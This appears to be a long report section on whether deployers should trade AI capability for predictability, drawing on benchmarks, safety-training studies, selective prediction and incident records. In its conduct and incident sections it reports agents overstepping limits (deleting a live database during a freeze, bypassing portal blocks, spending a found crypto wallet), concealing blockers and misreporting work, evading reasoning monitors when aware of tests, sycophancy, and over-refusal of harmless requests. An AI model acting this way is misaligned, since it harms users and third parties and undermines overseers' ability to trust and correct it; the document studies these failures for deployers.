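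Some of these comparisons make weak models look more predictable than they are, because a model that is close to guessing has little accuracy left to lose. Scoring errors can also make a model look less predictable. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models to reason before answering, measured accuracy on one test fell by 72% to 88% because the scoring program read only the first character of each reply. Scoring the same replies properly recovered nearly all of the loss. If accuracy drops sharply after a prompt change, a deployer should read some of the replies before concluding that the model is at fault.

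A model's settings can matter as much as its wording. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (Shahriar and Mastoi, 2026) tested very small models on writing 100 commands for other software, 20 in each of five categories. Each model ran once with a setting that always picks the most likely next word and once with a setting that picks at random among likely words. Under the random setting, the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models fell from 72 correct commands to 32. The larger model's total rose only from 75 to 79, but 34 of its 100 individual results changed.

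The larger model also failed on different requests under the two settings. Under the fixed setting, it failed only on all 20 weather requests and 5 web searches. A firm could send weather requests to another system and get 94% of the rest right. Under the random setting, the model got 70% of the weather requests right but only 81% of the others. The fixed setting is therefore better for a firm that can route requests by type, even though its average is lower. Shahriar and Mastoi ran the random setting only once, so another run might spread the failures differently.

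### Easy questions that need the right answer every time

If accuracy near 98% leaves little room for inconsistency, the strongest models should now be very consistent on easy work. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested this at Google in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). Their exam has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. To pass a family, a model has to be consistently right across repeated attempts and variants.

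The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter test they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Much of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time and fails at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. A separate defect in strong models therefore isn't needed to explain the result, but a 3% error rate is still too high for a job in which several easy steps all have to work.

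The steadiest models in Humanity's First Exam are among the strongest. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's new top model, scored 92.4%. In a group of 12 models, some leading and some faster and lighter, every model could solve at least 98.5% of the task families when given several chances, but the least steady passed only 18.6% on the stricter test. A test that measures only whether a model can ever solve a task would rate these models almost equally.

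Models probably fail more often on the exam than on easy work in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. This filter removed the easy questions that all five models got right every time, and it may have put those five at a disadvantage against newer models.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. A firm that expects customers to send photographs, as in state 2, should test its models on photographs, because a high score on written requests is weak evidence of how well they will handle images.

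### Longer tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long tasks can get before a model's success rate drops to a given level. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's estimates for GPT-4, from March 2023, are 4 minutes at 50% success and 37 seconds at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best result as of February 2026, they are 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%.

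Opus 4.6 can handle far longer tasks than GPT-4 at both 50% and 80% success. A deployer who needs 80% success could give it tasks about a hundred times as long. But the ratio of the task-length limit at 50% to the limit at 80% has also grown, from between six and seven for GPT-4 to about fourteen for Opus 4.6. The newer model's success rate declines more gradually as tasks get longer, so task length is a weaker guide to whether it will fail.

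The change in the ratio may not be real. METR has acknowledged that its collection contains relatively few tasks that the newest models can't do, which makes the longest estimates uncertain, and developers have since released stronger models. Even if the ratio hasn't changed, a firm that reads that a model can handle 14-hour tasks, and gives it such tasks, should expect it to fail about half of them.

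### Staying within bounds and reporting problems

An agent could also be unpredictable by taking unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's results for its 2026 models mostly suggest that the stronger model does this less. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, describes a test of whether an agent exceeds its permitted scope to finish a very hard or impossible task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public release, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a separate test of mistakes such as deleting data or sharing a document too widely, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra caused unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

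OpenAI sells the model and designed both tests. It also based the first test on an earlier incident, so the fall from 48% to zero may partly reflect a fix for a known problem. Still, the drop is too large to dismiss, and it is consistent with the lower rate of broken rules that the Princeton team found in other companies' models.

The next version, GPT-6.2, improved less evenly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

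A refund agent with this fault might fail to open a customer's receipt, decide the claim without it, and report the case as complete. The firm would then record a success. This kind of unpredictability is worse than an occasional visible error because it damages the information the firm uses to find errors. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in its coding product substantially reduce the omissions.

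The system card also gives a reason to doubt all tests of conduct. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), highlights its findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was in a test, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment. This problem grows with capability, since a weak model is less likely to notice a test. It applies much less to the exam questions and paraphrases, where recognising a test doesn't supply the right answer.

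### When a deployer faces a trade-off

The refund desk resembles settings where the stronger model is usually also the steadier one. Its rules are written down, the agent has few possible actions, and customers choose their own words. On τ-bench, recent frontier models lost little accuracy when researchers reworded the instructions, and they broke fewer rules than older models. If Model S is just an older or smaller model, Model C may well lead in both state 1 and state 2, as the table assumes, and by more than 5 in state 2.

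The trade-off is more likely to be real in open-ended work, such as web research. Several models lost much of their accuracy in such work when the instruction changed slightly, and newer models were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures. A smaller model can be the better choice if it fails on a fixed and recognisable group of tasks that the deployer can send elsewhere. It can also suit a deployer who needs the same outcome each time and can accept a lower success rate, though the deployer would have to check that the model isn't consistent mostly because it keeps failing the same tasks.

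Xu and Wu's comparison of GPT versions suggests that replacing a working model with a stronger one can break particular things a firm relies on, even if the stronger model is steadier in general.

Neither size nor average accuracy is a good guide to which small model is more stable, so the firm has to measure stability itself. This can be cheap, since running a few hundred old requests five times each, in several wordings, would have revealed most of the differences described here.

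None of these studies measures anything like state 3. Rabanser and colleagues reordered data fields and broke tools at random, but they note that they didn't test larger changes, such as a new version of the software the agent depends on. A takeover that brings new products and new refund terms is an even larger change. In case B, the choice depends mostly on whether Model C would lose 80 in such a month. If it would earn 40 instead, it would beat Model S in every state. The published measurements are compatible with either figure.

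## What it costs to make a model more predictable

A deployer that wants steadier results may not have to switch models. Developers can train a model to behave more predictably, and deployers can add checks and restrictions around it. Experiments that change a single system show the drawbacks of these measures more clearly than comparisons between models, which usually differ in many ways at once.

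### Adversarial training

The longest series of measurements of this tradeoff comes from image recognition. Researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a model misidentify a picture with high confidence. In adversarial training, developers search for the most damaging small change to each training image and train the model on the altered images. This makes the model harder to fool but usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images.

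Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used an artificial task to show why making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy. Each case belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. One feature equals the class 95% of the time. The other features are almost pure noise, but each leans slightly towards the right class. Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features, each with a lean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it indicates the right class 99.9% of the time.

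An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 turns the lean of 0.03 into −0.03, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so such a small shift can't disguise it. A model that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attacker. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a model's error rate on ordinary cases is at most δ, and the strong feature is right with probability p, then

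accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a model with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data doesn't raise these limits, because the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy is part of the task.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in real image data are well separated. In the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the closest two images from different classes are 0.212 apart, measured by the largest difference in any pixel value. Attackers in these experiments usually change each value by at most 0.031. Yang and colleagues proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands any change of up to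 r. This result doesn't apply to the artificial task, because its classes overlap.

The proof shows that such a classifier exists but not how to train one. In the same paper, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0% on images altered by an attacker, while one form of adversarial training gave 85.6% and 46.6%. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the adversarial training figures to 86.4% and 49.0%. Since dropout improved both, at least part of the lost accuracy came from the training methods. Still, if all errors are equally bad, the adversarially trained model with dropout is the better choice only when attackers have altered more than about 13% of the images.

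*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On ordinary images, the adversarially trained models lost an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the image collection and the type of attack. About half of the comparisons used a related design because no figure existed for the exact one. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle and lists extra unlabelled data among the partial remedies. So the conflict may not be inherent in these images, but in practice developers still lose accuracy. A refund firm can't use these percentages to estimate its own loss, because they come from protecting models against tiny changes to pixels, not against new products or reworded requests.

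### The safety tax

Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests, which makes one part of their behaviour more predictable. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how this training affected s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model. They trained it on 1,000 example refusals, using either short, fixed ones or ones that followed a long chain of reasoning. They report accuracy as an average over three tests of mathematics and science.

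| Version | Accuracy | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. Training on the reasoned refusals lowered accuracy much less, but it also reduced harmful answers much less. Huang and colleagues called the loss of accuracy a "safety tax". Its size varies between experiments. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by about 20% after training on the same kind of reasoned refusals, even with ordinary reasoning problems mixed into the training data.

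Part of the accuracy lost in safety training seems to come from training a model on text that another model wrote. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller version of s1.1 on short refusals, which cut its average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rewrote the examples in its own words, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and its safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. But with another set of examples, rewriting recovered only 3.4 points of accuracy.

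*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the training method instead. At each training step, it computes one adjustment to improve safety and another to improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety adjustment that would harm reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on safety tests rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while its average on general tests fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%.

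However, that version refused 47.7% of harmless requests that looked harmful, up from 4.7% before training. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced this to 22.3% but also lowered the safety score on two tests from 99% to 96%. Much of the harm to the model's usefulness therefore came from unnecessary refusals instead of weaker reasoning. A refund model with this fault might turn away an honest customer who mentions a stolen card.

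These experiments used open models and mostly a few thousand training examples, so they don't show how much accuracy a commercial model has lost to safety training. A deployer that can't retrain its model can only compare finished products, and should include refusals of legitimate requests in the comparison.

### Selective prediction

Even without retraining a model, a deployer can stop it from answering when it is likely to be wrong. In selective prediction, the model answers only if its confidence is above a threshold, and a person handles the rest. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who derived rules for weighing the cost of an error against the cost of declining a case. Two figures describe the result:

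coverage = requests the model answers / all requests

risk = wrong answers / requests the model answers

Suppose a refund model receives 1,000 requests and gets 900 right.

| Confidence | Requests | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 588 | 98% |
| Medium | 250 | 225 | 90% |
| Low | 150 | 87 | 58% |

If the model answers everything, coverage is 100% and risk is 10%. Handing the low-confidence requests to clerks reduces coverage to 85% and risk to 4.4%. Handing over the medium-confidence requests as well reduces coverage to 60% and risk to 2%. Clerks handle about 2.4 requests for each error they prevent in the low-confidence group and ten in the medium-confidence group.

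The earlier expected-value notation shows where to stop. A success is worth 1, an uncaught failure costs L and a hand-off costs k. The model should answer a group of requests if its success rate a satisfies

a − (1 − a)L > −k, or a > (L − k)/(L + 1)

With k = 0.5 and a loss of L = 5 from each failure, the threshold is 75%, so only the low group should go to clerks. If L is 20, the threshold rises to 93% and the medium group should go to clerks too.

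Neither coverage nor risk means much alone. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first looks more reliable, but the second might do equally well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

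Some current models make considerably fewer errors when they hand over questions that fall below a confidence threshold. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, asked 20 models 524 questions each, then asked whether they would keep or withdraw each answer and whether they would bet on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all questions, 96.6% of its most confident 80%, and 98.7% of its most confident 30%. Handing over the least confident fifth of the questions therefore cut the error rate on the rest from 7.3% to 3.4%. Reducing it to 1.3% required handing over another half of all the questions.

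A deployer can also estimate confidence from outside the model. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) uses a second model to score how probable the first model's output is. On tau2, a test for agents, accepting only the highest-scoring half of runs raised the success rate from 77.2% to 86.7%, although there were only 149 runs.

Developers can instead train a model to abstain, but the deployer then can't easily adjust its coverage. Zhang and colleagues trained three open models only to answer factual questions correctly, then applied an outside threshold that a deployer can adjust. At the same coverage, average risk was 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than with three methods that train a model to abstain. A firm that expects its error costs to change therefore has good reason to keep the threshold outside the model.

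### When confidence doesn't separate right from wrong

Selective prediction works only if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. In Cacioli's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers. It was right on 94.3% of those it kept and 94.4% of those it withdrew, so a threshold would have sent work to clerks without reducing risk.

DeepSeek-R1 did much worse. It was right on 85.3% of all questions but on only 11.3% of the tenth it was most confident about. It withdrew most of its answers, and 98.6% of the withdrawn ones were correct. A deployer that noticed this could reverse the rule and use the withdrawn answers, but it would have to check that the reversal also holds for its own requests, since Cacioli used a single set of questions. Every model whose confidence was informative overall also had at least one type of task on which its confidence was close to useless.

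Better calibration doesn't necessarily fix the problem, because calibration differs from discrimination. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model in three ways and compared the versions' confidence on questions they all got right with their confidence on questions they all got wrong.

| Training rewarded | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
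|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Correct answers and calibration | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Ranking right answers above wrong ones | 0.89 | 0.52 |

For the first version, almost no confidence threshold would be useful. Rescaling its confidence afterwards wouldn't help, because the answers would still be ranked in the same order.

Even the third version was of little use on unfamiliar material. Luo and colleagues set a target of 75% accuracy on medical exam questions, of which all three versions answered 57% to 59% correctly. The third version got 78.9% of its answers right, but it answered only 3% of the questions, so a doctor would have had to answer the other 97%. The 78.9% figure is also uncertain because it rests on about 38 questions.

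Having the same model check its answers can improve the ranking, but it requires another request. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-checking reduced the error rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1% on one test. On a test built around common misconceptions, it reduced the rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a simpler score that needed no self-check did better.

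Agents also have to recognise when not to act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks that tested both acting and abstaining. The average paired score was 45.7%, and no model exceeded 60%. Models were no more careful with tasks that changed something than with tasks that only looked up information. A firm therefore shouldn't assume that an agent will take more care when paying a refund than when reading a receipt.

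Changing conditions make this harder. If the model's confidence falls in state 3, it will hand over far more requests just when the clerks are busy with the takeover, but if its confidence stays high, its errors will get through unreviewed.

### Routing between models

A deployer can send difficult requests to another model instead of to a person. A router chooses a model based on the request, unlike the random split that limits regret. In Bunzel's comparison, an image-recognition system that combined an adversarially trained classifier with an ordinary one was 4.3 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model of any design. This was the smallest such loss among the 98 systems in its category.

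At the refund desk, the router could give familiar requests to Model C and unfamiliar ones to Model S. Suppose it sends Model S 5% of requests in state 1, half in state 2 and 60% in state 3. Suppose also that each model earns its usual average on the requests it receives. In case B, where failure is costly, the firm would then earn

- in state 1: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 60 = 98
- in state 2: 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 55 = 57.5
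- in state 3: 0.4 × (−80) + 0.6 × 30 = −14

The firm gives up 2 in an ordinary month and loses 14 instead of 80 in a bad one, so it would stay open. It also has to pay for a second system. Customers wait longer if one model has to try a request before the other receives it, but not if a quick check of the request is enough to choose between them.

The 60% figure matters most and is the hardest to test beforehand. A router is itself a model or a set of rules, and it may fail on new products as much as Model C does. If it caught only 10% of requests in state 3, the firm would lose 69. A simple rule, such as sending every product code from the competitor's catalogue to Model S, may be more reliable than a router that has to estimate difficulty.

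### Limits on output format

A deployer can also restrict the form of a model's answers. Shahriar and Mastoi asked five very small models for commands in JSON, a format that other software can read, and only 5 of 1,000 replies were valid as written. They then used a program to strip away surrounding text and recover the command, but 658 failures remained. Of these, 588 were commands the program couldn't read, and only 3 were complete commands with a wrong value.

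Software can prevent most formatting failures by blocking any next word that would break the required format, but the content can still be wrong. Most of the unreadable replies came from three models that almost never produced a correct command, and forcing those models to write valid JSON might only have made their mistakes harder to notice.

A format can also force a decision the model shouldn't make. If the only permitted answers are "approve" and "refuse", a model that can't open the customer's receipt has to choose one anyway. Permitting a third answer fixes this. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying business agents, counts a correct verdict of "indeterminate" as a valid result.

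Limits on payment amounts restrict the damage without making the model more accurate. If the software can't pay more than $100 without a clerk's approval, no single error can cost more than that. But customers with larger claims wait longer, and thousands of small errors can still add up.

### Repeated runs and voting

If a model's answers vary between runs, a deployer can run each request several times and use the most common answer. Suppose the answer is either "approve" or "refuse", and each run independently has a 90% chance of being right. The majority answer from five runs is then right 99.1% of the time.

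Voting lowers accuracy on requests that the model usually gets wrong. If each run has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority of five is right just 16.3% of the time. Suppose half the requests are like this, and each run has a 90% chance of being right on the other half. Voting then raises the consistency score defined by Rabanser and colleagues from 0.40 to 0.71, but the firm pays for five runs per request and overall accuracy falls from 60% to 57.7%. If the model always fails on the same requests, voting doesn't change the results.

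Running a model five times and taking a vote on the answers costs about five times as much as running it once, and takes five times as long if the runs happen one after another. In a small trial without specialised chips, the larger Qwen model that Shahriar and Mastoi tested averaged 31 seconds for a short reply, so five replies in sequence would take more than two and a half minutes. If an agent issued a refund on every run, it would pay the refund five times, so the firm has to hold back the payment until the vote is complete.

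The size of the majority can also measure confidence, with split votes going to a clerk. But *Proxy Confidence* found that agreement between runs becomes less informative as a model becomes more deterministic. A very stable model gives the same answer five times whether it is right or wrong.

### A longer menu

The payoff table for case B had two options. The firm can also use the router or have clerks check Model C's refunds before payment, as in case A, which makes four. The figures for case A leave out the clerks' pay, which is assumed here to be 8 a month. The expected values use the earlier probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The router's figures leave out the cost of running a second model.

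| Option in case B | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C alone | 100 | 60 | −80 | 74 | 110 |
| Model S alone | 60 | 55 | 30 | 56 | 40 |
| Both models with a router | 98 | 57.5 | −14 | 78.7 | 44 |
| Model C with clerks | 92 | 52 | 12 | 76 | 18 |

The router is now the best option by expected value, the clerks are best by minimax regret, and Model S is still best by maximin. Model C alone is not best by any of these rules. The router's lead over the clerks in expected value is small, and it disappears if the second model costs more than 2.7 a month. The clerks' figures also depend on the clerks being able to keep up in state 3.

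A threshold that works well with two clerks may fail with one, even with the same model, so the firm has to test each arrangement as a whole. *READY or Not* does this by treating human review as part of the system and assessing reliability, oversight and cost together.

Every threshold, routing rule or number of votes the firm considers is another option to compare, which makes the optimizer's curse worse. The firm can get a fairer estimate of how well its chosen arrangement performs by testing it on old requests set aside only for that purpose.

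## What deployers have done and what happened

Hospital researchers accepted lower accuracy in exchange for predictability in the 1990s, and their case is unusually well documented. Most later evidence comes from incident reports, developers' accounts of their own mistakes, and surveys.

### An accurate network set aside

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that tested ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, they had an AUC of 0.86, meaning that they gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor 86% of the time. Logistic regression, an older method that adds up a weight for each symptom or test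 result, had an AUC of 0.77.

The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky for real patients and used logistic regression. Another method, which produced readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care and the treatment worked. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent patients with asthma home.

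The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant patients, for example, might also have received prompt care, which might have led a network to treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The logistic regression model had the asthma error too, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

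So logistic regression was more predictable only in that people could foresee its failures. Testing either model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the error, because the pattern held for those patients too. The pattern would have stopped holding once doctors acted on the predictions, so using the model would itself have caused the distribution shift.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to a second set of 14,199 patients, on which the networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 AUC. They used a newer kind of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, such as age, plus a few terms for pairs of features. A doctor can inspect each curve and redraw it. This model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, which closed most of the gap with the networks. It learned the asthma pattern and also linked chronic lung disease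 and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death, two patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. In a 2017 AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the original network had probably learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease too.

The fear of further hidden errors therefore seems to have been justified. But nobody knows whether the decision saved lives, because the networks never went into a clinical trial, and relying on a model that ranks patients less accurately also means sending some of the wrong people home. The newer method's result suggests that the loss of accuracy was partly due to the tools of the time, but that result comes from the patients for whom the gap was already small.

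### Agents that exceeded their instructions

An AI agent's unexpected action can do damage before anyone can review it. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a company that sells software-building tools, when the agent deleted a live database. It did so during a freeze on changes and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent's later message to Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data was wrong, and he recovered it by hand.

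Replit's chief executive said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, make it easier to restore data, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. None of these changes requires a less capable model. In the refund example, they would raise Model C's result in state 3, much as having clerks check refunds before payment does.

OpenAI has published a longer series of incidents, which had reached 19 by mid-October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June. In one, a government website blocked an internal model, which got around the controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test and used it without permission to make a payment its task required. In both cases, the model's written reasoning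 raised the question of whether the action was ethical, but the model went ahead anyway.

The best-known case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly bypassed repeated blocks on the Medicare statistics portal and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information. They were angrier that OpenAI took months to tell them, a reaction described in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026).

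These agents caused trouble partly because they were persistent, and persistence is part of what makes an agent capable. A weaker agent might have given up when first blocked. But OpenAI's next model was stronger and, in the company's own tests, much less likely to exceed its permitted scope. A deployer alarmed by the incidents of June 2026 might therefore have had more reason to upgrade than to return to an older model. Several of the incidents also happened during OpenAI's own research and testing, so they may be weak evidence of how an agent would behave under the restrictions a careful deployer would add.

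Customers reported similar problems. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an incident monitor entry, says that the model deleted several developers' files and databases in July. The entry's summary is AI-generated and relies on the developers' accounts, so it is weak evidence about the cause. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, discussed a smaller case ABC News had reported. A user's AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It couldn't undo the removal.

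The person who lost a place at the gym had not chosen to use the assistant, and the Australian government had not chosen to use OpenAI's agent. The refund table includes only the firm's own benefit, so it overstates Model C's value if some of the harm falls on outsiders.

A case report can show that a failure is possible and sometimes how it happened. To estimate how often such failures occur, a deployer would also need to know how many tasks the same agents completed without trouble.

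### Updates, rollbacks and pinned versions

A deployer can also lose stability when the provider changes a model already in use. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update first seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, its term for this behaviour, and decided to trust the users' response.

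That response was poor evidence because one change in the update rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, so the trial partly measured what the model had been trained to achieve. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. It also promised to block future launches over doubts about a model's behaviour, even when the trial figures look good. In effect, it agreed to give up some measured improvement because of doubts it can't quantify.

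In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched the stronger GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days after users protested. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, and others had built routines around the model. The protests show that a sudden switch has drawbacks that test scores don't measure, but they don't show how many people were affected, since contented users had no reason to protest. GPT-4o was also the model whose flattery had caused the trouble in April, so users may value a familiar model despite its known faults.

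Firms that build on a provider's developer interface usually have more control than ChatGPT users over which version of a model they use. Many providers offer dated versions as well as a general name that always points to a recent one. Requesting a dated version is called version pinning. A firm that pins its version can run a new one on recorded requests, compare the answers, and switch only when it is satisfied. But pinning doesn't help with states 2 and 3, because customers and products can still change, and it lasts only until the provider retires the version.

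Some teams give up the gains from training a model on their own data so that upgrades are easier. Fourteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used models without further training. Teams said that this training takes a lot of work and that they may have to repeat it when they switch to a new version of the model. They preferred written instructions, which they can revise much faster.

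Providers can also switch models for individual requests. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This is a form of routing, but the developer sets the rule instead of the deployer. A deployer whose work includes such requests gets a less capable model for part of its traffic, whether or not that suits the task. It would need to test the whole service on its own requests, because the stronger model's benchmark scores don't measure the weaker one's answers.

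### What deployers report choosing

Few deployers seem to choose a weaker model because it is more predictable. Most of the engineers Pan and colleagues interviewed tried the most powerful models available and picked the one that did best on their task. The running cost was trivial compared with the pay of the doctors or senior engineers whose time the agents saved. Three of the 20 teams used open models, but did so to save money on large volumes of work or to comply with rules on sensitive data.

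These teams got predictability from the system around the model. In the survey, 47% of deployed agents took fewer than five steps before a person intervened. Of the 31 respondents who described their checks, 74% relied on people to review the results and 52% used another model as a judge. Every interviewed team that used such a judge also had human reviewers. Two of those teams sent low-confidence answers to experts and checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The sample can catch errors that the judge marked as high-confidence, which a confidence threshold would miss.

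Teams also chose settings where mistakes would do less harm. About half of the surveyed agents (52%) mainly served the deployer's own employees, and some interviewed teams had released their agents internally first for that reason. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, which left time for checks that a live conversation wouldn't allow.

The survey can't show that these restrictions work. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test questions and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. An insurance team learned of some errors only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Among survey respondents who had compared their agent with other software or with human workers, 83% preferred the agent. But Pan and colleagues analysed only systems in use or in pilot, so that figure excludes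 firms that tried an agent and abandoned it.

Unreliability was the most common concern among users in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026). In one week of December 2025, a version of Anthropic's Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users from 159 countries. When asked how AI could develop in ways contrary to their hopes or values, 26.7% mentioned unreliability and 22.3% mentioned jobs and the economy. Respondents named 2.3 concerns on average.

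In a separate count of everything people discussed substantively during the interview, 37% described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, while 22% said AI helped them make good decisions. About four-fifths of those who raised unreliability had seen it themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliable results, but lawyers were also the most likely to report that AI had actually improved their decisions. Their answers suggest that people will use an unreliable model heavily if they can check its work.

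The people interviewed were active users who had already found Claude worth using, and Claude both conducted the interviews and sorted the answers. No one asked them to choose between a stronger model and a more predictable one. A person who dislikes errors might want a more capable model, a more cautious one, or better warnings.

### Failure-rate limits in other industries

Long before AI, aviation and heavy industry had to decide how safe a system must be. Their standards set a maximum failure rate for each degree of harm. This is a form of satisficing, because a design that meets the limits is acceptable even if a safer one exists. The table below lists the limits in US and European guidance for large aircraft. The last column gives the number of failure-free hours needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a system meets each limit.

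| Effect of the failure | Highest average rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 3 billion (342,000 years) |

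Setting a separate limit for each degree of harm takes account of the size of a shortfall, which simple satisficing ignores. IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, also uses grades. For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown system, the lowest of its four levels allows between one failure in 10 uses and one in 100. The highest allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

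The last column of the table is based on the chance of n hours without a failure, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each hour has an independent probability p of failure. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p.

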